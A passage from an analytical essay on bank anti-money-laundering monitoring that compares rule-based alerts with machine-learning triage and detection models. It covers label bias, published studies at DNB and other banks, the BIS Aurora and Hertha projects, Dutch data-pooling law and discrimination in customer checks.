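| Rules alone | 30,870 | 900 | 100 |
| Rules, and a model adds alerts | 32,910 | 940 | 60 |
| Rules, and a model ranks alerts | 30,870 | 900 | 100 |
| Rules, and a model drops alerts | 6,804 | 810 | 190 |

A model that adds alerts is the only one of these designs that can find launderers the rules miss, and the bank can still show an examiner that it covers every standard red flag. The drawback is that the bank still pays to review all the old false alerts. The Wolfsberg Group says a new system should not simply be an addition to the old one. This design also misses laundering that breaks no rule and doesn't resemble anything investigators have reported before. The model can also learn from wrong labels. *AMLgentex* notes that monitoring systems may flag innocent accounts because of their links to suspicious ones, and a model trained on those flags could learn to do the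 same.

Ranking alerts is the mildest change. If reviewers finish the list, nothing is lost and they see the worst cases sooner. Like any triage model, though, it misses accounts that no rule flagged, and if the team can't finish the list, the lowest-ranked alerts are dropped without anyone having approved it. TD left thousands of alerts uninvestigated for almost a year.

Dropping alerts saves the most work, 24,066 reviews in the table, but it also removes the only person who might have noticed a mistake. An investigator who wrongly closes an alert leaves a note that a colleague can check. Nobody opens a dropped alert, so the 90 launderers in the invented bank who set off a rule and then got a low score leave no trace except the score. Their accounts also get no suspicion label, so the next version of the model cannot learn from them, or learns to treat them as innocent if the developers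 count dropped alerts as closed. Meanwhile, managers would see the false-alert share fall from 97% to 88%. Eddin and colleagues also suggest a hybrid that drops the lowest scores and ranks the rest, but it loses the same launderers if the cut-off stays where it is.

### Training on alerts alone

With a triage model, a bank's overall recall is the recall of the rules multiplied by the share of true alerts the model keeps, or 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in the table. Jensen and Iosifidis set out the conditions that would have to hold for the bank to score every customer with the same model, which it has already trained and paid for.

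Let x be a customer's features, y = 1 if the bank should report the customer, and s = 1 if the rules flagged the customer. Training on flagged customers estimates P(y = 1 | x, s = 1), but the bank wants P(y = 1 | x). The two are equal if, among customers with identical features, those the rules flagged are as likely to be ones the bank should report as those the rules didn't flag. The rules must also have had some chance of flagging every kind of customer the bank might need to report, that is, P(s = 1 | x) > 0 wherever P(y = 1 | x) > 0.

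Ordinary rules rarely meet this last condition. A rule fires on every account that meets its terms and on no others, so if the model's features include the amounts and dates that the rules use, P(s = 1 | x) is 1 for accounts that break a rule and 0 for all others. The condition then holds only if the rules already flag every kind of account that might be laundering, and in that case the model adds nothing. The model will still score a café that deposits $1,500 at a time, but only by extrapolating from cafés that deposited $3,000. Alerts from tellers or subpoenas help a little because they cover some accounts that broke no rule.

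Developers can also add customers nobody flagged. Jullum, Løland and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning*, trained a model for DNB, Norway's largest bank, on ordinary transactions as well as flagged and reported ones. They found that leaving out the ordinary transactions, or the alerts that investigators had looked into but not reported, could make the results worse. Including them helps, but it doesn't fill the gap, because any laundering the rules missed is labelled as legal, as with OCBC's unlabelled customers. In the invented bank, 16,000 unflagged accounts would include one or two launderers. Mislabelling them would do little harm, but the model would learn nothing useful from them.

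### Running both systems, and sampling below the line

Before a bank switches systems, it can run the old and new ones in parallel on the same payments for a few months and have investigators review the alerts from both. Alerts that only one system raised show what the bank would lose or gain by switching, but the comparison can't reveal laundering that both systems miss.

The Wolfsberg Group calls the parallel run an "artefact" of an era with poorer testing tools. It prefers to test the new system on past data, and it doesn't want banks to require a model to find everything the rules found, because some of the resulting reports were poor. It accepts that a bank should look at any good reports the new system would have missed. This position has some merit, since a new system shouldn't have to match a bad one. But past data contain verdicts only on accounts that somebody investigated. If the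 new system flags an account nobody looked at, someone still has to investigate it, and the group itself expects experts to rate samples of such alerts. Skipping the parallel run therefore saves less work than it seems to, and the group's members are the banks that would otherwise pay for the double review.

Comparing two systems side by side can also expose missing data. When TD Bank prepared to replace its system in 2023 and 2024, it compared the coverage of the old and new systems. According to FinCEN, one presentation to executives put the new system's extra coverage at $220 billion of transactions a month, an increase of 123%. Comparing the quality of past reports would not have revealed this, because payments outside the old system had raised no automatic alerts. The bank estimated it would need almost three times as many staff, and did little until a regulator learned of the gap.

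Banks can also test a cut-off by sampling accounts just below it. For the café rule, investigators might take 200 accounts whose cash deposits reached between $24,000 and $30,000 and treat each as if it had raised an alert. If they would report about the same share of these accounts as of those above the cut-off, the cut-off is too high. If they would report none, the bank is probably missing little suspicious activity.

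U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth largest, missed many reportable transactions by capping its alerts at the number its staff could handle. Its own sampling regularly found that it should have reported more than 25%, and sometimes as much as 80%, of the transactions it tested below the cap, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018). The bank responded by ending the sampling. A later review of six months produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 reports, or about one report for every 11 alerts, compared with one for every 25 at the large banks in the Bank Policy Institute's study.

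After another bank's settlement that February, evidently the one discussed above, a senior TD official assured an oversight committee that TD checked activity below the threshold of each of its rules. The Department of Justice found that TD had effectively stopped doing this by then, and that from 2018 to 2022 it tested the threshold of only one of its roughly 40 rules.

The same check works for models. A bank can review accounts that scored just under the cut-off, or a random sample of the alerts a triage model dropped. In the invented bank, one in 267 dropped alerts involved a launderer, so 1,000 extra reviews would find about four. That is too few to measure the miss rate precisely, but enough to show whether it is far worse than expected. The extra work would equal about 4% of the reviews the triage model saved.

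Sampling near a cut-off finds only near misses, so it would have missed TD's unmonitored ACH payments, which had no cut-off. Random reviews of all unflagged accounts would cover everything the bank holds and give every kind of customer the chance of review that the training condition requires. But in the invented bank, only about one unflagged account in 9,700 belongs to a launderer, so a team reviewing 500 unflagged accounts a month would find one launderer roughly every 19 months.

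## Do models find more laundering than rules?

Researchers usually test a model on accounts that a bank has already investigated, because reviewing unflagged accounts costs a lot and turns up little. Such a test can show that a model saves investigators work, but it provides much less evidence about whether the model finds laundering that the rules missed, which would be the bigger benefit. The best-documented results also date from before 2025 and use even older data.

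### Half a million alerts from one bank

The triage model that Eddin and colleagues built in 2021 cut a bank's false alerts by 80% and kept more than 90% of the true ones. Their data held about a year of alerts, covering roughly half a million transfers among 400,000 accounts. They trained on the oldest 60% of the data, used the next 10% to choose among 50 candidate models, and tested on the most recent 30%. They split the data by date because a model trained on December's cases would have an unfair advantage when tested on November's.

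The team fixed the 80% cut in false alerts in advance and compared how many true alerts each candidate model kept. The finding is therefore that about 90% of true alerts were kept. A model that used only each account's own payment history kept close to 80% of them. Adding counts of counterparties raised this by 11.6 percentage points, to about 91%. Random-walk features brought the total gain to 15.5 points, but this further gain disappeared once the team allowed for slow investigations, so about 91% is the realistic figure.

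Some of the "true" alerts may also have been for innocent accounts. The bank had marked individual transfers as part of a suspicious activity report, and the researchers treated the accounts at both ends of such a transfer as suspicious for that day. If a launderer paid a plumber, an alert on the plumber's account that day would count as true.

### A thousand alerts

The table applies the study's results, in round numbers, to a hypothetical bank whose rules raise 1,000 alerts in a month, 50 of which deserve a report.

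| | Rules alone | Triage using payment history | Triage using counterparty counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts to review | 1,000 | 230 | 235 |
| Alerts that deserve a report | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Unfounded alerts | 950 | 190 | 190 |
| False-alert share | 95% | 83% | 81% |
| Reportable alerts that nobody sees | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The better model cuts investigators' work by just over three quarters. The share of alerts that are false falls only from 95% to 81%, because so few alerts were true to begin with. An investigator who used to find one reportable case in every 20 alerts now finds one in about five. The model also removes five reportable cases from the queue, and nobody at the bank will know which ones they are.

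Whether the bank finds more laundering or less depends on what it does with the 765 reviews it saved. If it cuts the team, it reports five fewer cases a month than before. It could instead lower the thresholds on its rules and give the investigators the extra alerts. It would then report at least as many cases as before if at least one extra alert in 153 deserved a report. That is a low bar, given that U.S. Bank often found more than 25% of transactions reportable when it sampled below its alert cap. So a triage model can help a bank find more laundering indirectly, by freeing investigators' time. Eddin and colleagues didn't test this. Their stated goal was to reduce wrong alerts, which they contrast with work that aims to find new types of laundering.

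### The Norwegian test

Jullum and colleagues (2020) ran a harder test, of whether a model that used both flagged and unflagged transactions could do better than the alert system at the bank DNB. They trained it on 28,167 transactions from April 2014 to June 2016 and tested it on 4,967 from the following six months. The test set held 147 transactions that the bank had reported, 2,410 that had raised an alert but no report, and 2,410 ordinary ones that nobody had investigated. The model used about 1,100 variables for each transaction, including the age and nationality of sender and receiver and what each had paid and received over two months, by currency and payment type.

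Recall could not be compared directly because every reported transaction in the data had first raised an alert, so DNB's rules had caught all 147 and no model could catch more. The researchers devised a measure that fixes the share of reported transactions a system must catch and counts how many transactions it has to flag to get there. For example, if two systems must each catch 140 of the 147, one that flags 900 transactions does better than one that flags 2,000. On this measure, the model beat the bank's existing system.

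Eddin and colleagues also quote an AUC of 82% for the Norwegian model. This means that, given one reported and one unreported transaction chosen at random, the model gives the reported one the higher score 82% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The test counted a mistake whenever the model gave a high score to a transaction presumed to be ordinary, although nobody had investigated those transactions. Some of them might have been laundering that the rules missed. The test could therefore show that the model was more efficient than the rules, but not that it found laundering they had missed.

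Part of the model's success may also be circular. Eighteen of its original inputs described how often the sender's and receiver's earlier transactions had led to alerts, cases and reports. DNB's customers don't learn that the bank has reported them and can carry on as before, so the bank may report the same customer several times. A model can predict some of these reports from the earlier ones.

### Since then

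The DNB data behind these results are now ten years old. According to the Norwegian Computing Center's *Data-driven anti-money laundering*, Jullum has since supervised students whose more recent theses use the bank's transaction data. Other Norwegian researchers have studied an earlier step in the process. *Improving client risk classification with machine learning* (Reite, Karlsen and Westgaard, 2024) uses models to rate customers' risk.

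Other studies from the same period are hard to compare. In one reviewed by Jensen and Iosifidis, Zhang and Trubey tried six kinds of model on the US institution's 6,113 alerts, and a neural network did best. But there were only 34 reported cases, so each case changed recall by about three percentage points. Eddin and colleagues list one study whose model caught 52% of suspicious cases at a false positive rate of 5%, and another whose model caught 64% at 6%. The studies used different banks' data, so the second model wasn't necessarily better. Jensen and Iosifidis add that researchers in this field often don't disclose which features they used.

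In 2025, Malkovski built a triage model at LHV Bank that cut false alerts by 40%. The alerts concerned single payments, for example to or from a high-risk country, rather than patterns over time. Reportable cases were scarce, so Malkovski trained a type of autoencoder to generate artificial ones for the training data. To help avoid dismissing true alerts, the system dismisses an alert only if the model is highly confident, for example above 95%, and sends the rest to a person. A 40% cut would leave 570 of the 950 false alerts in the example above. Even if the model kept all 50 true ones, 92% of the remaining alerts would be false.

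That is half the reduction that Eddin and colleagues reported. The caution about dismissing alerts may be one reason, and another may be that LHV knows little about the people behind its payments.

Banks can also reduce false alerts by tuning their existing rules, so a fair test would compare a model with well-tuned rules. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that Gupta, Dwivedi and Jain cut alerts by 5.4% without losing any suspicious activity by adjusting several thresholds together. That reduction is small compared with 40% or 80%, though a triage model that removes 80% of false alerts also loses some true ones.

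### What companies claim

Direct evidence that models find more laundering has to come from banks where the model raises alerts itself. HSBC is the best-known example. It reports that its Google system finds two to four times more financial crime with 60% fewer false positives, which no triage model could do. If those figures held in the 1,000-alert example, the bank would have 380 false alerts instead of 950, and between 100 and 200 cases to report instead of 50. Between 66% and 79% of its alerts would be false.

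If the claim is right, it is the strongest evidence available that models find more. But it consists only of ratios, without counts of accounts or cases. "Financial crime" presumably means what HSBC's own investigators judged suspicious, so the bank could double that number either by finding more launderers or by reporting weaker cases. HSBC and Google built the system together, so neither is a neutral judge of it. I still expect that some of a difference that large is a real gain.

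Other commercial claims are vaguer. Oracle, which sells such software, tells banks in *Anti–Money Laundering AI Explained* that replacing rules with AI can improve how well they identify suspicious activity by up to 40%, a figure it credits to McKinsey. This is a best case, and a 40% gain means little without knowing how good the rules were.

In the abstract of *Using Automation and AI to Combat Money Laundering*, a University of Strathclyde white paper, Basu and Tetteh (2024) promise a case study on how well AI detects laundering, but the paper contains no experiment. The closest it comes is a retelling of McKinsey's account of a large US bank that had far fewer false positives after it added more data and linked its systems with machine learning. Basu and Tetteh give no figure for the reduction. They mention that the bank's database had identified customers and transactions incompletely,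 so part of the improvement may have come from repairing the records. The rest of the paper mostly describes technologies and suppliers' products, including Feedzai's.

### "Below 3%" against "over 95%"

A comparison in a survey by Nie and colleagues makes models look far better than any of these results do. They write that a model had false positives below 3%, compared with over 95% for rule-based systems. They credit the model's figure to a 2024 study by Bi, Trinh and Fan, who combined boosted trees, a neural network for sequences and an anomaly detector. Elsewhere in the survey, Nie and colleagues call both numbers "false positive rates".

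The 95% has to be the false-alert share, since no bank could run a system that flagged 95 of every 100 innocent customers. The 3% is less clear, but the survey gives one more number that helps. The model had an F1 score of 0.91, where F1 combines recall (R) with precision (P), the share of alerts that are correct:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the model caught 90% of the suspicious cases, an F1 of 0.91 means that about 8% of its alerts were false. For that share to be below 3%, the model could have caught at most about 86% of the cases. This is possible, but at OCBC, even narrow rules aimed at one kind of customer produced 39% false alerts.

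The 3% could instead be the false positive rate. With 90% recall and an F1 of 0.91, that would mean about 28% of the cases in the test data were suspicious. Researchers often build test sets with far more suspicious cases than a bank would have, because there are too few real ones to work with. At the invented bank with a million accounts, a 3% false positive rate made 97% of alerts false, and even a 1% rate would make 92% of them false.

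The second reading seems more likely to me. On that reading, the comparison is between a model's false positive rate and the share of the rules' alerts that are false, so it may give no indication of which system is better. The comparison is also hard to reconcile with the survey's summary, in which AI systems reduce false positives by 50–90%, since going from 95% to 3% would be a reduction of 97%.

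Some of the survey's other high scores come from outside banking. One system, for instance, scored an F1 of 98.2% on a public set of bitcoin transactions. Jensen and Iosifidis note that the makers of that set used rules of thumb to label 2% of the transactions as illicit and 21% as legitimate, and left the rest unlabelled.

### What the labels record

The bank studies above all count a case as "found" if an investigator reported it. That is some distance from finding laundering.

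Malkovski, who spent almost three years as an analyst and reviewed around 10,000 customer profiles, writes that usually only a very small proportion of reported transactions involve real crime. Analysts sometimes report a payment only because they lack the information to rule crime out, so a report doesn't always mean that the customer looked criminal. Jullum and colleagues accept this but argue that it doesn't matter to a bank, because Norwegian law requires it to report suspicion, and whether a court later convicts the customer is in principle not the bank's concern. Their model predicts what DNB would report, which is a reasonable goal for a compliance department.

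Accounts that no rule flagged cause a different problem. If reports come only from alerts, then for an account with features x:

P(report | x) = P(alert | x) × P(report | alert, x)

A model trained on reports, with everyone else labelled innocent, learns how likely an account is to be reported, which can be much lower than the chance that it is being used for laundering. Suppose 1,000 accounts pass money on within an hour, and 200 of them belong to launderers. The bank's rules flag a tenth of the accounts, including 20 of the launderers' accounts, and investigators report 10 of those 20 and no others. The model learns that accounts like these have a 1% chance of being reported, although 20% of them are used for laundering. It gives them a low score, so nobody looks at them, and the next model learns the same thing.

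Researchers then use the same labels to score the model. Suppose a model flags 45 of the 50 known cases, plus 20 accounts that no one has ever checked, all of which belong to launderers. A test on past data would count those 20 as false alerts, and a model that merely copied the rules would score better. In the study of 335 suppliers, investigators had identified 23 colluders, and Badal-Valero and colleagues treated the other 312 suppliers as honest. They reasoned that any colluders still hidden among the 312 should show up as the model's mistakes. So a bank that wants to find new laundering should look closely at its model's false alerts, at least those on accounts that nobody has checked.

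Banks learn which card payments were fraudulent because the victims complain. Jensen and Iosifidis point out that laundering has no direct victim, so it can go unnoticed for longer. Banks also get little feedback on the reports they file, so their mistakes tend to stay in the data.

Some researchers have found better labels. OCBC labelled some of its mules using police seizure orders, which are closer to proof than an analyst's suspicion. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study in which Colladon and Remondi labelled 288 clients of an Italian factoring firm, which buys other companies' unpaid invoices, by whether they had a connection to a money laundering trial. Colladon and Remondi's model did very well, but few firms have that many clients with links to trials, and the trials only cover people the police had already noticed.

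### Unusual behaviour or laundering?

Canhoto (2021), in *Leveraging machine learning in the global fight against money laundering and terrorism financing*, argues that because of these gaps a bank's model can learn what unusual behaviour looks like but not what laundering looks like. Canhoto interviewed 20 managers, analysts and other staff at one large British bank and watched some of them work. The bank had several sources of information about laundering, and each had a serious fault.

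Convictions are the most reliable source, but they are few and arrive months or years late. For example, staff learned that two people convicted of belonging to al-Qaida came from an area with many businesses of one type, so they examined the accounts of such businesses there. The pattern became less useful when a change in the law later restricted that trade.

Court orders for a customer's records come sooner and more often. But the bank doesn't learn what crime the police suspect or whether the case ends in a conviction. One trainer described a garage whose account received money from a single foreign country and sent it out again, but paid no wages or bills. The bank learned only later that the garage was dealing in stolen cars.

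The bank also grouped similar customers and looked for unusual ones. In one trade that staff suspected of tax evasion, most businesses deposited round sums such as £1,230, and a few deposited exact sums such as £1,237.50. The bank could tell from the data which group was unusual, but not which was evading tax. One manager thought honest traders would deposit exact amounts, which would make the majority the suspicious group.

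Canhoto concludes that there is little scope for supervised learning, and that unsupervised methods can at best pick out unusual behaviour for people to investigate.

But rules have the same gap. The British bank's routine monitoring ran on rules, and Canhoto found that it too flagged unusual transactions rather than laundering. Staff sometimes changed a threshold because there were too many alerts to review, without any new information about criminals. They once gave more weight to personal accounts with no home phone number, but dropped that condition when many ordinary customers gave up their landlines. The people who wrote these rules knew no more about who was guilty than a model's developers would have. When the bank discovered a new scheme linked to caravan parks, rules did let staff respond quickly by adding a filter for that type of accommodation.

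Some of the obstacles were also specific to that bank at that time. Its system couldn't read free text, and it had so little computing power that staff had to switch off one query to run another. A bank with modern software would not have those problems, though it would still lack reliable labels.

Jensen and Iosifidis disagree with Canhoto directly, writing that their review shows "ample scope" for both supervised and unsupervised methods. I think both sides are partly right, because they mean different targets. The studies in the review show that models can learn to predict which customers investigators will report. Canhoto asks whether models can learn who launders money, and none of those studies of bank alerts tests that. The difference doesn't matter much if reports are a good guide to laundering, but if only a few reports concern real criminals, as Malkovski believes, a model could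 predict the reports almost perfectly and still do little about crime.

The evidence gives less support to Canhoto's preference for unsupervised methods. Jensen and Iosifidis found that studies of these methods often include little evaluation, typically because they have no labels to test against. Lorenz and colleagues, who did have labels, tried seven unsupervised methods on the bitcoin data, and all seven did substantially worse than a supervised model. Bitcoin transactions may differ too much from bank payments for this result to be conclusive.

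### A test that could settle it

A bank can run a model and its rules in parallel to see which finds more laundering, without knowing how much laundering there is. Suppose an unknown number L of its customers are launderers, and the model finds T₁ of them and the rules find T₂. Recall is T₁/L for the model and T₂/L for the rules, so the ratio of the two is T₁/T₂, which doesn't depend on L.

The investigators shouldn't know which system raised an alert, because someone who trusts the model, or resents it, may judge its alerts differently. It would also help to give some alerts to two investigators, to see how often they agree. If they disagree on a third of the cases, a small difference between the systems isn't good evidence that one is better.

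The comparison takes less work than it sounds because alerts that both systems raise count equally for each. The bank only needs to review a sample of the alerts that one system raised and the other didn't. In the invented bank with a million accounts, the model added 2,040 alerts, 40 of them for launderers. Reviewing 500 of these would turn up about 10 launderers, and the bank could estimate that the model had found roughly 20 to 60 that the rules had missed. The bank would also need to sample the alerts that only the rules raised.

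Reviewing a random sample of unflagged accounts could show how many launderers both systems miss, but it takes much more work. If a sample of n accounts contains no launderers, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. If the bank reviewed 500 of the 967,090 accounts that neither system flagged and found no launderers, there could still be up to about 5,800 among them. To show that fewer than 100 remained, it would have to review about 29,000 accounts and find none, which is almost as much work as reviewing all the alerts its rules raise.

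A bank can learn more from the same number of reviews by sampling unevenly. It could review one in 20 of the 10,000 unflagged accounts with the highest scores, and a much smaller share of the rest. Each launderer found in the high-scoring group would then count as 20 in the estimate, to represent the accounts not reviewed. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a related method by Deng and colleagues, who used earlier results to choose the next account to investigate. It clearly beat random selection, though on only 92 accounts. Reviewing unflagged accounts would also give the bank labels for accounts its rules had never picked out, which it could use to train its next model.

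All of this still measures suspicion rather than crime. The financial intelligence unit could help the bank get closer to measuring crime by telling it, a year or two later, which reports had helped an investigation. The bank could then compare the share of useful reports from each system. This would help account for reports that should never have been filed, but not for launderers nobody reported. And if the police mostly act on reports about people they already know, a model that is good at finding people they don't know will look worse than it is.

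Banks could run a cheaper version with records they already hold. Police and courts regularly ask banks for the records of customers under investigation, and many of those investigations start with something other than a bank's report, such as a drug raid or an informant. A bank could take the last 200 such customers, leave out any whose case began with its own report, and check which of them each system would have flagged before the request arrived. Neither system chose these customers, so the comparison wouldn't favour the rules the way one based on past reports does. It would cover only the kinds of crime police pursue, and some of the 200 would turn out to be innocent.

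## Does the extra data explain the gain, and may banks use it?

A bank that replaces its rules with a model often gives the model more data than the rules used. If the bank then finds more laundering or raises fewer false alerts, the improvement could come from the learning method, the added data or both. A bank that doesn't know which may pay for device feeds and news subscriptions that don't improve the results, and may keep personal data it can't justify holding.

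The usual way to measure what one kind of data contributes is to remove it, retrain the model on the rest and see how far recall falls. The learning method, the test months and the number of alerts have to stay the same. Retraining matters because a model that relies on a column does worse when that column is blanked out than a model that never had it. To measure the contribution of the learning method, the bank gives the rules and the model the same data.

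### Removing network data

Eddin and colleagues ran a similar test on real alerts. They added network features to payment history, which measures the same difference as removing them. Counterparty counts raised the share of true alerts kept by 11.6 percentage points, random walks by 13.4, and the two together by 15.5.

Removing the counts from the full model lowers its score by 2.1 points, and removing the walks lowers it by 3.9, but removing both lowers it by 15.5. The two sets carry much of the same information, so the model can largely make up for losing one by using the other. Removing only one set at a time would therefore wrongly suggest that network data hardly matter. A fair test has to remove whole families of data together.

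Once the team allowed seven days for investigations, the walks alone added at most 6.4 points. Neither weighting the counts by the money transferred nor using a longer history brought any further gain. The model did best when the network held one day of ordinary payments and about 30 days of suspicious ones, but a bank could copy this only if it learned within a day which payments were suspicious.

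All these features came from payments the bank already held, so the gain doesn't measure what a new source would add. Few published studies have removed payment text or device signals from a model and measured the effect on real bank alerts. A bank with a working model and past cases can run this test with little work, but the result will probably understate the value of the new data, because any launderer whom only that data would expose is recorded as innocent in the past cases.

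### Aurora

Two projects of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, used artificial payments to measure what a wider view of the data adds. Because the payments were simulated, the researchers knew who the launderers were.

*Project Aurora*, a BIS Innovation Hub study whose first phase ended in 2023, planted laundering networks in synthetic payments and compared four machine-learning models with a set of rules. It tested the rules and the models on the same three views of the data: one bank's own payments, all payments in a country, and payments across borders. With one bank's payments, the rules found at most 25% of the launderers and the models found more than twice as many. With the cross-border view, a graph neural network found about 80%. If the rules found 25%, the method accounts for at least 25 of the 55 points between the rules and the best result,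 and the extra data for at most 30.

Most supervised models also produced fewer false positives than the single-bank rules, about 40% fewer when the models were limited to one bank's data and about 75% fewer with the national view. The rules became more efficient with the national view too, so pooled data would help even a bank that uses only rules.

The tests behind these numbers favored the models in some ways. The researchers trained the models on perfect labels, which no bank has, and assumed that laundering patterns stay the same over time. They also chose the benchmark rules. On the other hand, they didn't tune the models.

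The project also tested ways to pool data without exposing customers. The team first planned to encrypt everything with a method that allows calculation on encrypted data, but the encrypted payments were too big to process. Instead, it encrypted the account identifiers and added random noise to the payment data. With that protection, the cross-border system found about 75% of launderers. Encryption doesn't make the data anonymous, because whoever holds the key can trace a record back to a person.

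Federated learning lets banks train a shared model without sharing their payment records. Each bank trains a copy on its own data and sends only the changes in the model's internal numbers to a central server, which merges them and returns the improved model for another round. Every bank benefits from the others' cases, but none can follow money through the others' accounts, and an attacker might still reconstruct some data from the changes.

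In Aurora, fully federated learning cut false positives by 40%, no more than the banks' separate models had. The BIS Innovation Hub gives two accounts of the federated system's recall. In one, it was slightly below the 70% that another design reached. In the other, the system found twice as many launderers as the single-bank rules, which would put its recall at about 50%. If the second account is right, federated learning added little to what each bank could do alone. In 2025 the Hub began a second phase, which aims at real-world trials.

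### Hertha

The other project, *Project Hertha*, examined what the operator of a payment system could add, since it already handles payments between all the banks. The BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England simulated 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks and 308 million transactions over a year. About 1% of accounts took part in one of 2,000 laundering schemes, which followed ten patterns drawn from published reports and expert advice.

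The banks had full data on their own customers, while the payment system had records of every bank's payments, limited to the time, amount and purpose of each payment and the coded identities of the two parties. Both used boosted trees and flagged 1% of accounts, so only the data differed. In a third arrangement, the banks fed the payment system's risk scores into their own models.

| Share of illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the system's scores |
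|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New patterns | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All patterns | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Because the number of flagged accounts roughly equalled the number of illicit ones, the bottom row also approximates the share of alerts that were correct. The network data therefore reduced the share of false alerts from about 56% to 51%. The BIS Innovation Hub calls the improvement "material, but small". It was largest for schemes that spread money over many accounts at many banks, and detection accuracy doubled for some of those. The gain also depended on how the banks used the scores. Taking the higher of the bank's score and the payment system's brought no overall gain.

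The learning method sometimes mattered more than the data. On new patterns, adding the network scores raised the banks' average precision, which summarises the accuracy of alerts across all cut-offs, from 0.12 to 0.15. Replacing the boosted trees with a transformer on the same combined data raised it further, to 0.24. An anomaly detector, which uses no labels, found 6% of illicit accounts from the payment system's data, while the supervised model found 39%.

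Hertha had no business accounts, news or company registers, so it can't show whether those sources are worth having. Some schemes plainly need data beyond payments. Aurora's researchers note that detecting trade-based laundering, in which criminals misprice goods to move value abroad, may require invoices, shipping records and price indices.

### The Dutch banks' joint company

In July 2020 five Dutch banks (ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and Volksbank) set up Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), a company that looked for laundering in their pooled real payments. According to Mondaq's *Joint Approach To Money Laundering By Dutch Banks Under Fire* (2024), an article by a firm that advises bank customers, the banks shared transactions above €100 whatever the customer's risk rating. Privacy Web's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken*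 adds that TMNL replaced identities with codes and monitored only corporate customers.

The government drafted a bill to give joint monitoring a firmer legal basis. The Council of State, which advises on Dutch legislation, called the plan massive and unprecedented, according to an official briefing note published by the Eerste Kamer, the senate. Officials doubted in the note that parliament would find the monitoring necessary and proportionate, and discussed limiting it to high-risk customers. In a debate recorded by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, one member cited the data protection authority's warning of mass surveillance.

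European law then overtook the bill. In a February 2024 letter, *Bestrijden witwassen en terrorismefinanciering* (Tweede Kamer, 2024), the finance minister explained that the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation would let banks set up joint facilities but limit the transaction data they share to specific groups of customers. Supervisors must check each facility before it starts, and banks must take safeguards such as replacing names with codes. The Dutch government had wanted each country to decide whether to allow such pooling, but no other government in the Council pressed for this.

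That July the banks decided that TMNL's model was incompatible with the regulation and began to wind TMNL down, according to O'Donoghue's *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations* (2024). The Dutch financial intelligence unit called the decision "premature" and pointed to a scheme in which businesses in parcel delivery, construction and care pay staff partly with criminal cash, according to O'Donoghue's *Dutch FIU laments 'premature' wind down of TMNL* (2024). In October 2025 the Dutch legislature passed the bill without the data sharing, leaving only a ban on cash payments of €3,000 or more to traders in goods, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Netherlands introduces ban of cash payments of EUR 3000 or more* (2025).

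Limiting the pool to high-risk customers protects most people's privacy, but it removes much of the reason for pooling. The café in Ohio started with a low risk rating, and so do many mule accounts. Hertha's gains came mostly from schemes spread over many accounts, and a pool of only high-risk customers would leave out many of those accounts. Hertha's design intrudes less on privacy, because the payment operator already has the data and returns only a score.

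### What more data can spoil

News and other outside sources bring errors that payment records don't have. Suppose a bank with a million customers reads in the news that prosecutors have charged 200 people with laundering, ten of whom are its customers. If each name also belongs to five other customers, a name search yields ten correct matches and 1,000 wrong ones. If the ages in the news reports rule out 49 in 50 of the wrong matches, 20 are left, twice as many as the correct ones. Allowing for different spellings catches more launderers, but it also adds wrong matches, mainly among customers whose names come from another alphabet.

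A reviewer can clear a wrong match in a minute if it is the only reason for the alert. In a model, the match raises the customer's score a little, other changes such as a house move or a new job may raise it further, and the reviewer may see only a high total.

News also goes out of date. Newspapers that report an arrest often don't report the acquittal, so an old story can raise a customer's risk score for years. A business rival could also plant a false accusation, and a launderer could pay for flattering profiles, which would work best against models that treat signs of respectability as evidence of low risk.

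A student or recent immigrant may have only a few weeks of payments, no credit history and several blank fields. If past money mules often had new accounts, a model can learn that blank fields are suspicious, and it will then give honest newcomers higher risk scores because they are new. Collecting more fields makes this worse, because newcomers will lack those too.

Fields can also stand in for nationality or religion. The Dutch Banking Association gives the example of cross-border payments, which banks have good reason to watch but which may produce more alerts on customers born abroad. Deleting the nationality field doesn't solve this, because the countries a customer sends money to, the language of the payment messages and the place of birth carry much of the same information. Similar overlap explains why removing one set of network features barely hurt the model of Eddin and colleagues.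 A bank can check whether the remaining inputs still reveal nationality by training a second model to predict it from them.

### Who gets checked

Dutch authorities have collected much of the recent evidence on whether laundering checks discriminate. The main source, *Onderzoek naar de anti-witwasaanpak in de bankensector* (2026) by the national audit office, the Algemene Rekenkamer, examined how bank checks affected religious institutions, hospitality businesses and politically exposed persons. The last group are people in prominent public positions, whom the law requires banks to check more closely.

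Mosques and migrant churches had far more trouble with the checks than Catholic and Protestant churches. The audit office saw signs of discrimination and noted that the finance minister had known of the possibility since April 2022. Most hospitality owners, by contrast, reported no serious consequences, although structuring rules are meant for cash businesses like theirs.

The Algemene Rekenkamer didn't examine the banks themselves, so its findings don't show whether rules, models or staff caused the difference. Nobody knows how many reports the banks filed on these groups, or how many of those reports uncovered laundering, so nobody can show that the heavier checks matched a higher risk. The audit office partly blames the Dutch central bank, whose long enforcement programmes led banks to impose strict checks that didn't reflect risk. Banks' reports of unusual transactions rose from nearly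 250,000 in 2020 to more than 530,000 in 2024.

Some of the harm happens after the alert. ING apologised in May 2025 for how it questioned customers during laundering checks, according to Dutch News' *ING apologises for discriminatory impact of anti-fraud checks* (2025). *Combating Discrimination by Banks* (2026), a report by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, covers communication with customers as well as detection. The AFM expects boards to set out a vision on the subject.

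The Dutch Banking Association advises banks to assess a model's fairness before its output can affect anyone. It suggests two measures. One compares each group's share of alerts with its share of customers, and the other compares false positive rates between groups. Because almost all customers are innocent, the two measures will usually give nearly the same result for a system that monitors every account.

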